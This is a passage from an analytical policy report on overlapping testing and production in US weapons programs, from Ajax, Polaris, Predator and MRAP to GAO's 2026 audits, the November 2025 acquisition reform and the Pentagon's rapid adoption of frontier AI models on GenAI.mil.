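Ignored warnings contributed more to the injuries than overlap did. David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, investigated the injuries and reported in December 2021 that about 300 people had been exposed to the noise and vibration. Three years earlier, an Army safety notice had identified the need for design changes to reduce vibration, but nobody acted on it. King found that the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such discomfort. Soldiers would have had to ride in the trial vehicles even in a fully sequential program, and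 the same neglect would have injured them. Stopping the trials at the first serious warning would have protected them whether or not production was under way.

Overlap may still have made people slower to listen. If a company has hundreds of hulls in production, admitting a basic design fault is very expensive for the company and embarrassing for the officials who approved the schedule. Clive Sheldon, a senior lawyer who reviewed the program for the ministry in 2023, found that officials had been reluctant to pass bad news upward and had given too little weight to the concerns of the experts running the trials, but he found no deliberate attempt to mislead ministers. It is hard to say how much of this reluctance came from the schedule rather than the ministry's culture.

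After several years of modifications and further trials, the ministry declared in November 2025 that Ajax had reached initial operating capability. Later that month, around 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration during an exercise on Salisbury Plain, and the Army stopped training with the vehicles while it investigated. The earlier overlap doesn't easily explain the symptoms, because the Army had already put the modified vehicle through its trials. The trials may not have reflected how ordinary units drive and maintain their vehicles, or some of the vehicles may have been in worse condition than those tested.

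## Programs where early fielding worked

Advocates of concurrency cite the Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I missiles, the Predator drone, and the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq. These cases need the same scrutiny as the failures, because a weapon that turned out well might have turned out just as well if the buyer had waited for the tests. Most of these systems also reached the troops with serious defects, so it matters why the troops could tolerate the defects.

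### Cold War missiles

The Navy began developing Polaris, a nuclear missile for submarines, in late 1956 and planned to have it at sea in 1963. After Sputnik it brought the date forward to 1960, which meant building the submarines while engineers were still testing the missile. A shipyard made the first one by inserting a section of missile tubes into an attack submarine it had already started building. That submarine fired a Polaris from underwater in July 1960 and left on patrol with 16 missiles in November. To meet the date, the Navy accepted a range of about 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500, then fielded a longer-range model in 1962.

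The warhead had a worse defect, which nobody knew about at first. A warhead should not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its conventional explosive at a single point. The designers couldn't achieve this for Polaris without more nuclear tests, which the United States had suspended from 1958 to 1961, so they added a mechanical safety device. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), corrosion kept the device from completing its arming operation in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. A large fraction of the Polaris warheads would have been duds, and the number was growing as they aged.

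Overlap was only partly to blame. The Navy would have had to wait until at least late 1961 for full nuclear testing, and the tests might still have missed a fault that developed with age. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris with a live warhead, and the warhead worked. Miller and colleagues had reason to stress faults that only nuclear tests could resolve, because they worked at the laboratory that designed the warhead and were arguing against new limits on such tests. But ordinary inspections revealed the corrosion.

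Minuteman, the Air Force's solid-fuel missile, went on alert in October 1962, less than two years after its first full flight test. A flaw in the first stage gave the earliest missiles much less range than planned. The Air Force put them in Montana, where they could still reach targets in the Soviet Union, and fixed the range in later missiles. Guidance units in the next model, Minuteman II, failed far more often than expected, which took many missiles off alert in the mid-1960s.

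The Minuteman I warhead had a safety problem like the one in Polaris, and scientists worried that radioactive aging would weaken its explosion. The Pershing I warhead raised the same two concerns. The aging problem affected seven warhead designs in all, so having several kinds of missile gave less insurance than it seemed to.

Pershing I, a shorter-range Army missile, appears to be the clearest success. Glass reports that the Pentagon approved its production more than two years before field testing began, and that it met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases. This evidence is more believable because it comes from the same 1970 presidential panel that recommended a general rule against overlap.

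The defects were tolerable largely because nobody had to use the missiles. The missiles deterred an attack as long as Soviet leaders believed that enough of them would work, and a fault that neither side knew about didn't change that belief. In a nuclear war, such a fault would have mattered a great deal. The United States also had bombers and other missiles, so it never depended on Polaris alone.

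The value of the time saved is harder to judge. A history from the Navy Department Library credits the high-priority missile programs with the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, though the Navy isn't neutral about its own missiles. The Soviet lead that had justified the hurry turned out not to exist. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

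Overlap alone doesn't explain why the ballistic missiles did well. The Air Force also compressed the schedules of two long-range cruise missiles, Snark and Navaho, which it was developing in the same years for the same purpose. Snark finished six years late, and Navaho was three years behind when the Air Force canceled it. Foote found that the cruise missile offices had turned to overlap only after falling behind, and that they had no alternatives when a component proved difficult.

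The ballistic missile program planned its overlap from the start and designed its tests around that overlap. Suppliers tested each part intensively before anyone combined it with others. Engineers then tested the subsystems and fired the whole missile on the ground. With few exceptions, they flew only components built to the production design, so that each result applied to the missiles coming off the line.

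### The Predator drone

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven drone that sends live video to commanders. It was first built to show whether such an aircraft would be useful. The military sent it over Bosnia in 1995, a year after its first flight, and later over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. By March 2002 the Air Force still hadn't declared that the Predator had reached initial operational capability, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002).

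In 2001 the Pentagon's test office reported that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". Crews couldn't launch it in rain, snow, frost or fog. It was unreliable, it located targets poorly, and it couldn't stay long enough over an area 400 miles from its base. Its pictures weren't accurate enough at the required distance of 30,000 feet, so it had to fly lower, where it was easier to shoot down.

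Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, Predator teams were among the first American troops in central Asia. They sent video straight to AC-130 gunship crews, who could study a target before arriving. An Air Force general who had read the testers' report told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "it's working well with us."

The testers were right about the Predator's flaws. At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan campaign, two of them because ice had formed on their wings. AccessWDUN, a local news site, reported that users coped with the flaws partly by keeping the aircraft on the ground unless the weather was perfect. But the testers were comparing the Predator with its written requirements, while the users compared it with satellite and spy-plane pictures that were often days old. A drone that flies only in good weather can fall short of its requirements and still be far more useful than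 old pictures.

The test office itself was moving in this direction. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), its director, Thomas Christie, wanted to tell officials what a system could already do, not only whether it had passed. The office was also looking for programs to speed up where enough was known to be sure that the system would help in its present state. In wartime, it is more useful to ask whether a demonstrator would help as it is than whether it has passed, but a commander still needs the testers' list of defects to answer that.

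The crashes were tolerable because nobody was aboard. A Pentagon briefer called such drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, according to a transcript posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Air Force bought seven or eight spare Predators a year to replace those it lost. One aircraft cost about $2.5 million, so the roughly 20 Predators lost by early 2002 cost about $50 million. CounterPunch's *Flying Blind* (2001) put the losses in testing at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it counted each aircraft at $25 million, the price of a whole system of four aircraft and a ground station.

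Arming the Predator reduced this tolerance for error. A crash still did not endanger the crew, but a drone that located targets poorly could now kill the wrong people. In early trials, Predators fired 16 missiles at old tanks, and 12 hit.

Early fielding also left the Air Force with a drone that was hard to keep in service. Curt Cook of the test office argued that this happened to most of the military's early drones. His 2008 presentation, *Perspectives on Acquisition, Test, and Early Fielding of UAV Systems*, described a "dual-program problem" in which engineers had to support the immature drones already in the field while developing the ones the military had meant to buy. Cook thought reliability should have come first, but it had not. To have a 90 percent chance of completing a 24-hour mission without a failure, a drone needs to average 228 hours between failures.

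The Predator's larger successor, the Reaper, did better. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2011) reports that after tests in 2009, the test office found the aircraft suitable, and effective at attacking targets. By then it had been flying combat missions for about two years.

### Mine-resistant vehicles

By July 2008, roadside bombs and similar devices accounted for about 75 percent of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon responded with the MRAP, a heavy truck with a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. Manufacturers already had suitable designs, so the Pentagon set minimal requirements and bought what existed. *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan 2009), a GAO testimony, describes how it did this.

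The Marine Corps signed contracts with nine companies in early 2007 and ordered four test vehicles from each. One company couldn't deliver its vehicles in time and another's didn't meet the minimum requirements, so the Marines ended both contracts. The remaining designs went through three rounds of developmental tests against increasingly powerful threats, and the Marines based further orders on the results so far. They ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began, and thousands more before testing ended in June 2008. The factories had delivered 9,121 vehicles by that May, and troops would have had none of them if the Pentagon had waited for the last test.

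The longest delay in the MRAP program came before the first contract. Marines in the field asked for 1,169 mine-protected vehicles in February 2005, but the Marine Corps decided to send armored Humvees instead. It took 21 months to sign the first MRAP contract and another 11 to equip the first units. At a U.S. House hearing, one member pressed the Marine Corps about an internal study that blamed its leaders for failing to act on the request. Overlapping testing and production can't recover time lost before officials decide to buy.

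The early testing focused on whether the vehicles protected their crews. The Army's evaluators rated every model survivable, but effective and suitable only "with limitations". The vehicles were large and heavy, handled badly off the road, and gave their crews a restricted view. More than 300 soldiers interviewed in the field were satisfied overall, but thought the vehicles poorly suited to narrow city streets and rough country. Commanders could mostly keep the vehicles on roads in Iraq, but Afghanistan had far fewer roads.

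The military had to modify designs and fix vehicles it had already received, and it put new suspensions on many of those in Afghanistan. It also bought a lighter all-terrain version for an estimated $12.5 billion. GAO found that this version performed well and arrived ahead of schedule. Buying from several companies had raised output but left mechanics with several sets of parts and procedures. SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) called the program a "poster child" for buying without regard to upkeep, and argued that later upgrades cost more because nobody had planned for them.

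Whether the vehicles saved many lives is still in dispute. Program officials reported a casualty rate of 6 percent in bomb attacks on MRAPs, compared with 22 percent for armored Humvees and 15 percent for the Abrams tank. Comparing these rates is risky because they reflect the size of the bombs as well as the armor, and insurgents probably used their biggest bombs against tanks. Violence in Iraq was also falling steeply when most of the MRAPs arrived, so a drop in total deaths is weak evidence that the vehicles saved lives.

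The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan used restricted Army data to track units as their vehicles changed. In work published in 2012 and 2013, they found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with armored ones, such as the later Humvees, had saved lives in infantry units at a reasonable cost. Replacing those armored vehicles with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths further. Their method could miss a benefit if units received MRAPs just as they moved to more dangerous areas, and counting deaths leaves out the injuries the vehicles prevented.

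By July 2009 the Pentagon had about $22.7 billion to buy the vehicles. To justify that amount at $7.5 million per life saved, the economists' limit for a worthwhile purchase, the new vehicles would still have to have saved about 3,000 more lives than the ones they replaced.

Rohlfs and Sullivan's finding, if correct, is a reason not to have bought so many MRAPs. It is much weaker evidence against concurrency, because more tests on a proving ground would not have shown how much difference the vehicles made in the war. Concurrency did create a risk that the Pentagon would buy thousands of trucks that couldn't withstand a blast, but the first tests had largely removed that risk.

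### What program managers said

Foote asked the 20 Air Force managers interviewed in 1986 what made overlap workable. Fifteen gave it qualified support, mostly for weapons needed to counter a serious threat, and five opposed it. A staff officer had picked them for their experience with concurrent programs, so their views may not have been typical. Foote suspected that the people who maintained the aircraft would have answered differently.

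Every manager who discussed technical risk wanted it to be low. "You can't have any invention," one said. Several wanted to fix the requirements at the start and leave improvements for later versions. Some programs spent about a year with rival contractors before full development, testing engines or circuits to find out whether the technology worked.

Their other advice mostly concerned preparing for things to go wrong:

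- Put the hardest tests early, on vehicles close to the final design, and protect the money for test vehicles when budgets shrink.
- Set aside funds for design changes, and leave room for them in the design, such as spare computer memory.
- Hire people who have already lived through a round of retrofits.
- Keep a good working relationship with the contractor, which the managers mentioned more often than anything except low technical risk.

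The managers disagreed about contracts. Some thought fixed prices led contractors to deny problems, because the contractors would have to pay for the repairs. One said a company had been helpful under a contract that covered its costs but "started stonewalling" under a fixed price. At least one other manager preferred a fixed price. They also disagreed about whether overlap saved money. Senior managers were more likely to mention long-term savings, while those dealing with retrofits talked about the cost of the repairs.

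### Conditions the successes shared

The table compares the successes with the canceled DIVAD anti-aircraft gun.

| Condition | Cold War missiles | Predator | Mine-resistant vehicles | DIVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proven components | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Rival designs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poor alternative in the field | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
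| Money for fixes or replacements | Yes | Yes, for spare aircraft | Yes | Unclear |

The missiles required a great deal of invention, which broke the managers' first rule. The Air Force compensated by funding alternatives, which few programs can afford. Proven parts and well-funded alternatives both seem to reduce the same risk.

DIVAD met nearly all the conditions and still failed. It combined a proven tank chassis, a proven gun and the radar from the F-16 fighter, and two companies competed to build it. Foote thought DIVAD might have failed however much time it had, because Soviet helicopters were improving and the Army had committed to a particular gun and radar. Parts that work separately may not work together, or may together make the wrong weapon. The conditions make overlap less risky, but they don't replace a test of the whole system.

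In the successful programs, people could also use the early versions in ways that avoided many of their known defects, though the managers didn't emphasize this. The Air Force based short-range Minutemen in Montana, Predator crews waited for clear skies, and commanders kept MRAPs on roads when they could. In the Second World War, the Army restricted the first several hundred P-47 fighters to noncombat flying while engineers changed the design. No one could work around the fault in the Polaris warhead while it remained undiscovered.

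### The problem with studying successes

A list of successes can't show that these conditions caused them. Suppose the Pentagon fields 40 weapons early, all urgently needed, and ten turn out well. Someone who studies only those ten may conclude that urgency makes overlap work, even though the 30 failures were needed just as urgently. DIVAD is a useful check, but it is only one failure, and a famous one.

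Less famous failures are common enough to matter. In fiscal 2004, DOT&E reported to Congress on 14 systems and found two ineffective and seven unsuitable. It warned that more systems were reaching the field despite such results. Some of these may have become useful later, as the Predator did, but few people write histories of the ones that didn't. Foote interviewed managers of programs still running, so the interviews have a similar gap.

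The verdict on a weapon can also depend on when it is given. In September 1986, Foote called the B-1B bomber "very successful" and a counterweight to the bad publicity about concurrency. Two years later, Glass cited it as an example of what worried Congress. The Predator's reputation improved within a few months, although the aircraft had hardly changed.

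## Audits of the Pentagon's fast-track and software programs

The builders of Polaris and the MRAP could skip steps because the country was afraid or at war. The Pentagon now has official ways to move faster in ordinary times, and every year GAO audits the programs that use them. Its audits show whether removing steps gets weapons to troops sooner and how it affects testing.

### What the fast routes remove and require

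Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 for weapons that a military service can prototype or field within five years. Its rapid prototyping path should end with a working prototype that troops could use. Its rapid fielding path is for proven technology that needs little more development before production.

Congress exempted both kinds of program from the usual process for setting joint requirements. It also excluded them from the legal definition of a major program, however much they cost, so the legal limit on production before operational testing doesn't automatically apply to them. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that 14 of the 23 middle-tier programs it reviewed were expensive enough to qualify as major without the exclusion.

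The services must still send the Pentagon data on each program's cost, schedule and technology, and plan what will happen after the five years. Pentagon policy reserves the route for capabilities mature enough to be finished in time, but doesn't define how mature that is. Programs may also use the route to develop their technology further, which partly defeats the purpose.

The software acquisition pathway, open since 2020, covers all kinds of software, including software inside weapons. A short statement of needs replaces the long requirements document, and the program signs an agreement with its future users about how they will take part. Developers release small working versions and test each one as they build it. The first version must be ready for use within a year, and new versions must follow at least once a year.

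The older way of buying software has had some expensive failures. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites, then canceled it in April 2026. GAO had found in 2019 that the program was neglecting users' feedback and accumulating unresolved problems.

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for all software development in weapons and business systems. GAO counted 51 weapon programs that used modern software methods, but only three used the pathway, up from none the year before. Two of those three moved to it after their five years in the middle tier had run out. The third, an infantry vehicle called the XM30, uses it only for additional software. GAO therefore has almost no results for judging the pathway that most resembles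 how developers update AI models.

GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing also found that the software rules included some of the frequent, repeated testing that successful companies use, while the middle-tier rules largely didn't. The middle-tier rules removed steps without including guidance on how to test quickly. Only four of 19 middle-tier programs reported to GAO that they had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another route.

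### What GAO found in 2026

For its July 2026 assessment, GAO sent questionnaires to 72 programs, gathered their cost reports and planning documents, and interviewed officials. It left out classified programs and missile defense. It checked some answers against documents, but most of the information came from people with an interest in looking good, and their judgments can differ. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the Army's own review of a new short-range air defense missile found some technologies less mature than the contractors had reported.

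The average of over 12 years to deliver a first capability is probably too low, because it leaves out six major programs that have no current delivery date. The 43 major programs that had already delivered took about 11 years on average. Another 17 that had a future delivery date were expected to take more than 12. Eight programs had postponed supporting steps, such as operational tests, without changing their delivery dates. Unless those dates slip too, the programs will have to do the tests in less time or finish them after delivery.

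The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 middle-tier programs. A year earlier, GAO had put the figure at $44.5 billion for 20 programs. The increase came mainly from large new programs. The combined cost of the 16 programs GAO reviewed in both years fell by 1 percent.

The main problem is that the services put many programs on the middle-tier route before their technologies are mature. GAO rates technologies on a nine-step readiness scale and generally calls one mature at step seven, when engineers have shown a prototype working in its real operating environment. For satellites it accepts step six, because testing in space is difficult. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technologies. Some were at step three or four, meaning the parts had worked only in a laboratory.

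GAO tracked eight of the 23 current fast-track programs and found that seven still had immature technologies. This doesn't mean that nearly all 23 do. But 11 programs since 2018 had started without identifying their critical technologies. The XM30 vehicle program took seven years to identify its own, and then found that several were immature.

Programs that start with immature technology rarely finish on time. In 2025 GAO looked at seven former middle-tier programs that had started with immature technology, and none was ready for production or fielding when its middle-tier effort ended. The Air Force's project to put new engines in the B-52 bomber began in the middle tier, then moved to the ordinary route, and is now expected to deliver its first capability 14 years after it started.

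The F-15EX fighter did much better. It entered the middle tier with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it would probably have been an easy program under any acquisition process. The comparison is better evidence of which programs suit a five-year limit than of how much time the fast track saves.

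GAO recommended that fast-track programs start only with mature technologies, or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, as it often has before, but GAO says that nearly all its recommendations since 2022 for building iterative development into acquisition policy remain undone. Even a completed recommendation may change little. In 2025 GAO asked the services to check whether future programs were adopting good development practices, and the Air Force satisfied GAO by adding a slide to the template for its program reviews.

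### A jet trainer and a hypersonic missile

Boeing's T-7 will replace the T-38, the jet, about 60 years old, that the Air Force uses to train fighter pilots. The T-7 is an ordinary major program, not an official fast-track one, but its production still overlaps heavily with testing. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force approved production in April 2026. Most developmental testing won't finish until April 2028, and lower-priority tests will continue until May 2029. GAO attributed the program's delays largely to extra engineering analysis, slow software work, and test aircraft that couldn't fly for lack of spare parts and maintenance staff.

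The program office argues that it has to weigh the risks of the T-7 against those of continuing to fly the T-38. It is starting production in phases and will commit to each later batch only if the aircraft meets set criteria. It also expects little hardware redesign. This defense is reasonable because the early batches are small and an instructor can avoid maneuvers that nobody has tested yet.

That defense is weaker for the parts a pilot must rely on. The complete escape system had been tested, but the program didn't plan to finish qualifying it until after the production decision. The Air Force also won't test the aircraft in flight together with its ground-based simulators until July 2027, nearly three years later than planned.

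The program office also says it has achieved "a minimum viable product approach", though GAO found it had no plan for such a product. Operational testing of even the initial capabilities is due to finish in April 2028, two years after the Air Force approved production.

The Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, or HACM, is a middle-tier program. A rocket accelerates the missile, which then flies on an air-breathing engine at more than five times the speed of sound. Raytheon is to supply 13 missiles during rapid prototyping: seven for tests, four spares and two for operational use. To stay within five years, the program cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. In January 2026 officials told GAO that they had "effectively zero margin left in the schedule".

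The program was also testing parts while engineers were still finishing the design, so a failed test could force them to redesign key parts. The Air Force wanted to buy more missiles to keep the factory busy, then start rapid fielding in the last quarter of 2026, before the prototyping effort ended. Officials considered the first three flights critical to that decision.

A few successful flights prove little about a missile's reliability. Suppose a missile works only 55 percent of the time and each flight's outcome is independent. It would pass seven tests in a row about one time in 66, five in a row about one time in 20, and three in a row about one time in six. Engineers learn more from real flight tests than whether the missile worked, because they study how each part behaved. But each flight is also a chance to test different conditions, and the program gave up two flights.

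HACM had also adopted some of the practices GAO recommends. Officials had chosen a small initial set of capabilities, prioritized those they could field fastest, and asked users for their views. The program still planned to buy missiles before it knew whether they worked.

### GAO's alternative

GAO recommends iterative development, its version of incremental delivery, which it modeled on 14 companies known for innovative products. These companies begin with what users need most instead of writing a full specification. They design and simulate a product, show it to users and revise it. Then they build a prototype with all the hardware and software working together, and test it where people will use it. If a part isn't ready, they save it for a later version. When the design meets the most important needs, they stop changing the hardware, manufacture that version and start on the next.

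GAO says these companies also reconsider at least every six months whether a product is still worth building. They hold back most of the money until they have tested the design of the minimum viable product. This lets them cancel failing products early, whereas the Pentagon tends to spend for a decade before it cancels.

Rapid retesting often depends on a digital twin, a computer model that constantly receives data from the physical product. Engineers can try a change on the model before they build it. They have to keep checking the model against the real product, so it can speed up physical tests but can't replace them.

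Because its rounds often overlap, people can easily mistake iterative development for concurrency. The table compares the two.

| | Concurrency | Iterative development |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Usually fixed at the start | Revised after each round |
| A part that isn't ready | Goes into production anyway, with a retrofit later | Waits for a later version |
| Testing of a version | Continues after production or fielding begins | Finishes before users depend on the version |
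| Largest spending | Begins before the tests are complete | Begins once tests support the design |

Buying in numbered versions doesn't make a program iterative. The Space Force is buying missile-tracking satellites in batches called tranches, each supposed to benefit from the one before. According to GAO, the first operational demonstration of Tranche 1 was due in January 2027, less than six months before the first Tranche 2 launch and 13 months after the Space Force awarded the Tranche 3 contracts. Any flaw the demonstration reveals may already be in the next two designs, and the Space Force can't bring satellites back from orbit to retrofit them.

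The Army's augmented-reality headset, IVAS, had a similar problem. The Army has developed three versions since 2018 without producing one that soldiers can use in combat. It bought nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, except for some it may use for testing. The Army could have learned the same things for much less money by placing smaller orders.

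Few programs do what GAO recommends. It assessed 48 of them, and counted those with plans as well as those already following a practice:

| Practice | Programs, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 45 |
| A minimum viable product that meets all of GAO's criteria | 16 |
| A formal agreement with users about their part in development | 13 |
| A digital twin of the whole system | 4 |

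Almost all programs ask users for their opinions, but few give them a formal role or are willing to deliver less at first. Even in the fast-track middle tier, 14 of 23 programs did not plan to develop a minimum viable product.

Some programs have good reasons to resist iterative development. HACM officials think it makes little sense to maintain a digital twin of every missile when each one flies once. Managers of the Sentinel nuclear missile decided that a minimum viable product didn't suit nuclear deterrence. Officials in charge of the new presidential aircraft say its performance requirements can't change. GAO's evidence is also limited because GAO chose the companies partly for their success. The case for iterative development therefore rests more on its logic than on proof that it has produced better weapons.

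### The November 2025 reform

Hegseth announced a broad reform of weapons buying on November 7, 2025. The order put the whole system on a "wartime footing" and renamed it the Warfighting Acquisition System, as Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) explains. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a leaked draft: "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also prioritized speed.

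The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself, gives the reasons. The Pentagon wants to field technology faster than its adversaries and be able to increase production in a war. The strategy notes that the number of main weapons contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five, and that commercial companies now advance faster than the defense industry. The Pentagon also wants to buy products that are available sooner, even if they don't meet every requirement, and wants officials to "accept more risk" and stop treating compliance with rules as success.

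The advocates' best argument is that every month of delay leaves troops with older equipment. GAO says nearly the same thing and agrees with much of their case. The reform encourages programs to drop requirements so they can deliver sooner, which is part of iterative development. But it also encourages them to skip the tests that show whether a product works, which is quite different and leads to concurrency.

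The Pentagon plans to buy more test equipment, improve its ranges and hire more testers. It wants developmental and operational testers to share their work, which GAO also recommends. But it also plans to return oversight of most programs' testing to the military services and to rely more on simulation. Technical experts will answer to the executives who run the programs, and will help reduce the testing a weapon needs for certification and acceptance. Some of that testing may be redundant, but an expert who answers to the person responsible for the schedule may find it harder to insist on a test that could cause a delay.

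Middle-tier programs will have less supervision too. The Pentagon is moving approvals to the lowest level the law permits and abolishing the advisory boards that reviewed these programs. A data system will flag programs with worrying costs, schedules or performance, and senior officials will step in only when necessary. That could save time, but only if the data are reliable. The system could miss a program that keeps its delivery date while postponing its tests.

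The Pentagon also wants to pay bonuses to managers who take risks that turn out well. If it pays them when a weapon is delivered, some bonuses will go to managers whose weapons have flaws that nobody has found yet. Its plan to keep managers in their jobs longer should help, because more of them would still be there when the retrofits begin.

The reform depends on experienced staff, because officials need more expertise when they must decide quickly how much testing is enough. But the Pentagon has been losing such staff. In GAO's survey, 37 of 48 programs reported staff cuts. One had lost 38 percent of its core team in a year and replaced only a third of those who left.

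Moshe Schwartz, a defense acquisition specialist, points out that the ideas in the reform are not new (Schwartz (2026), in *Department of War Acquisition Reform*). Congress has since adopted some of GAO's advice in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the executives in charge of groups of programs to use iterative development and allows them to stop failing work. In June 2026 GAO said it was too early to see tangible results from the reform.

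## The record so far of frontier AI in the US military

The Pentagon was already using frontier AI when it announced its November 2025 reform. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, issued in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after a dispute with the Pentagon, also contains evidence about how the military tests these models.

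In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Even the full $800 million would be very little next to the cost of a major weapon program.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for using commercial AI models in unclassified work. At first it offered only a government version of Google's Gemini. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes Hegseth's message telling the whole workforce to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

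A new weapon usually goes to one unit first, but GenAI.mil was meant for all three million military and civilian staff from the start. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported in April that more than 1.3 million people were using it. Most seem to have used it lightly. In May the Pentagon counted "tens of millions of prompts" over the first five months. If that means 20 million to 90 million, the average user sent 3 to 14 prompts a month.

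Mistakes on GenAI.mil should rarely be dangerous, because people use it mainly for paperwork. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used it to draft descriptions of contract work in hours instead of weeks. Pentagon and OpenAI officials said they didn't want the platform's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

Agents could make mistakes harder to catch. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. By April, users had built more than 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil, with a Google tool that requires little or no coding experience. These agents may handle the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. Nobody could thoroughly test each of that many agents, and any of them may start to behave differently if Google replaces the model they run on.

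Of the four developers, only Anthropic had a model in the Pentagon's classified work before 2026, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. DefenseScoop could not determine which of them already had security approval to operate on those networks.

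Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the agreements "long overdue". Kahn also thought the Pentagon needed to train its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out the policy behind this expansion on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memo, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The memo describes military AI as a race and says that "speed wins". It orders the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for vendors' latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

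The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* advises contractors that the Pentagon may now choose suppliers partly by how often they update. The 30-day target starts at a model's public release, so a developer could test for an extra month before release without missing it. Any testing the Pentagon does after release uses up part of the 30 days.

The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fielding, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring rules, and requires officials to eliminate any that inhibit rapid fielding. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, Hegseth said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

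The board can't waive the laws on operational testing. But those laws mainly cover major weapon programs, and a subscription to a commercial model may not count as one. So whether anyone has to test such a model on military tasks depends largely on the Pentagon's own policies, which the board can set aside.

Only one sentence of the memo deals with the risk of going too fast. In it, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. The memo doesn't define the word, so it could also mean agreement among the Pentagon's offices, but the research meaning fits a memo about AI better.

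If Hegseth did mean the behavior of models, the claim is reasonable for some uses and doubtful for others. A model that drafts travel forms can save time from its first day, and its mistakes do little harm. But the memo applies the same rule to a project called Agent Network, which is to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A mistake in that work could kill people before anyone noticed it, and no later update could undo that. The expected-cost comparison can therefore favor fielding a model quickly for travel forms but testing it longer for targeting.

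Much of the memo resembles the incremental delivery that GAO recommends. It calls for field experiments, feedback "within days not years" and systems whose components can be swapped. It also requires measurements of speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models' answers, but not of how often models make mistakes. An official following the memo could therefore report rapid progress without knowing whether the error rate had risen.

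### The 30-day target and the actual dates

The first deliveries took much longer than 30 days. The table compares the dates for GenAI.mil.

| Model | Starting point | Expected on GenAI.mil | Available on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial release, February 2026 | – | April 2026 |
| Grok, from xAI | Pentagon agreement, December 2025 | Early 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, from OpenAI | Announcement, February 9, 2026 | Early July 2026 | August 31, 2026 |

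Only the Gemini row can be compared with the memo's 30-day target, because it tracks a new version from a vendor already on the platform. A Google executive said that the platform's users got Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after commercial customers did, nearly twice the target. Some of them had used it in preview mode for several weeks before that, so the Pentagon could argue that the delay was closer to 30 days.

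The Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil well before either was ready. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT was joining Grok and Gemini there, but Grok had not arrived either. A news report on the website of JTNC, a military networking center, gives "early 2026" as the promised date for Grok. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the planned product on February 9, and staff could first use it 203 days later.

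ChatGPT was also out of date when it arrived. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reported that staff initially got version 5.4 of OpenAI's Terra model, although OpenAI had already released 5.6. A person familiar with the work said the newer version would follow soon.

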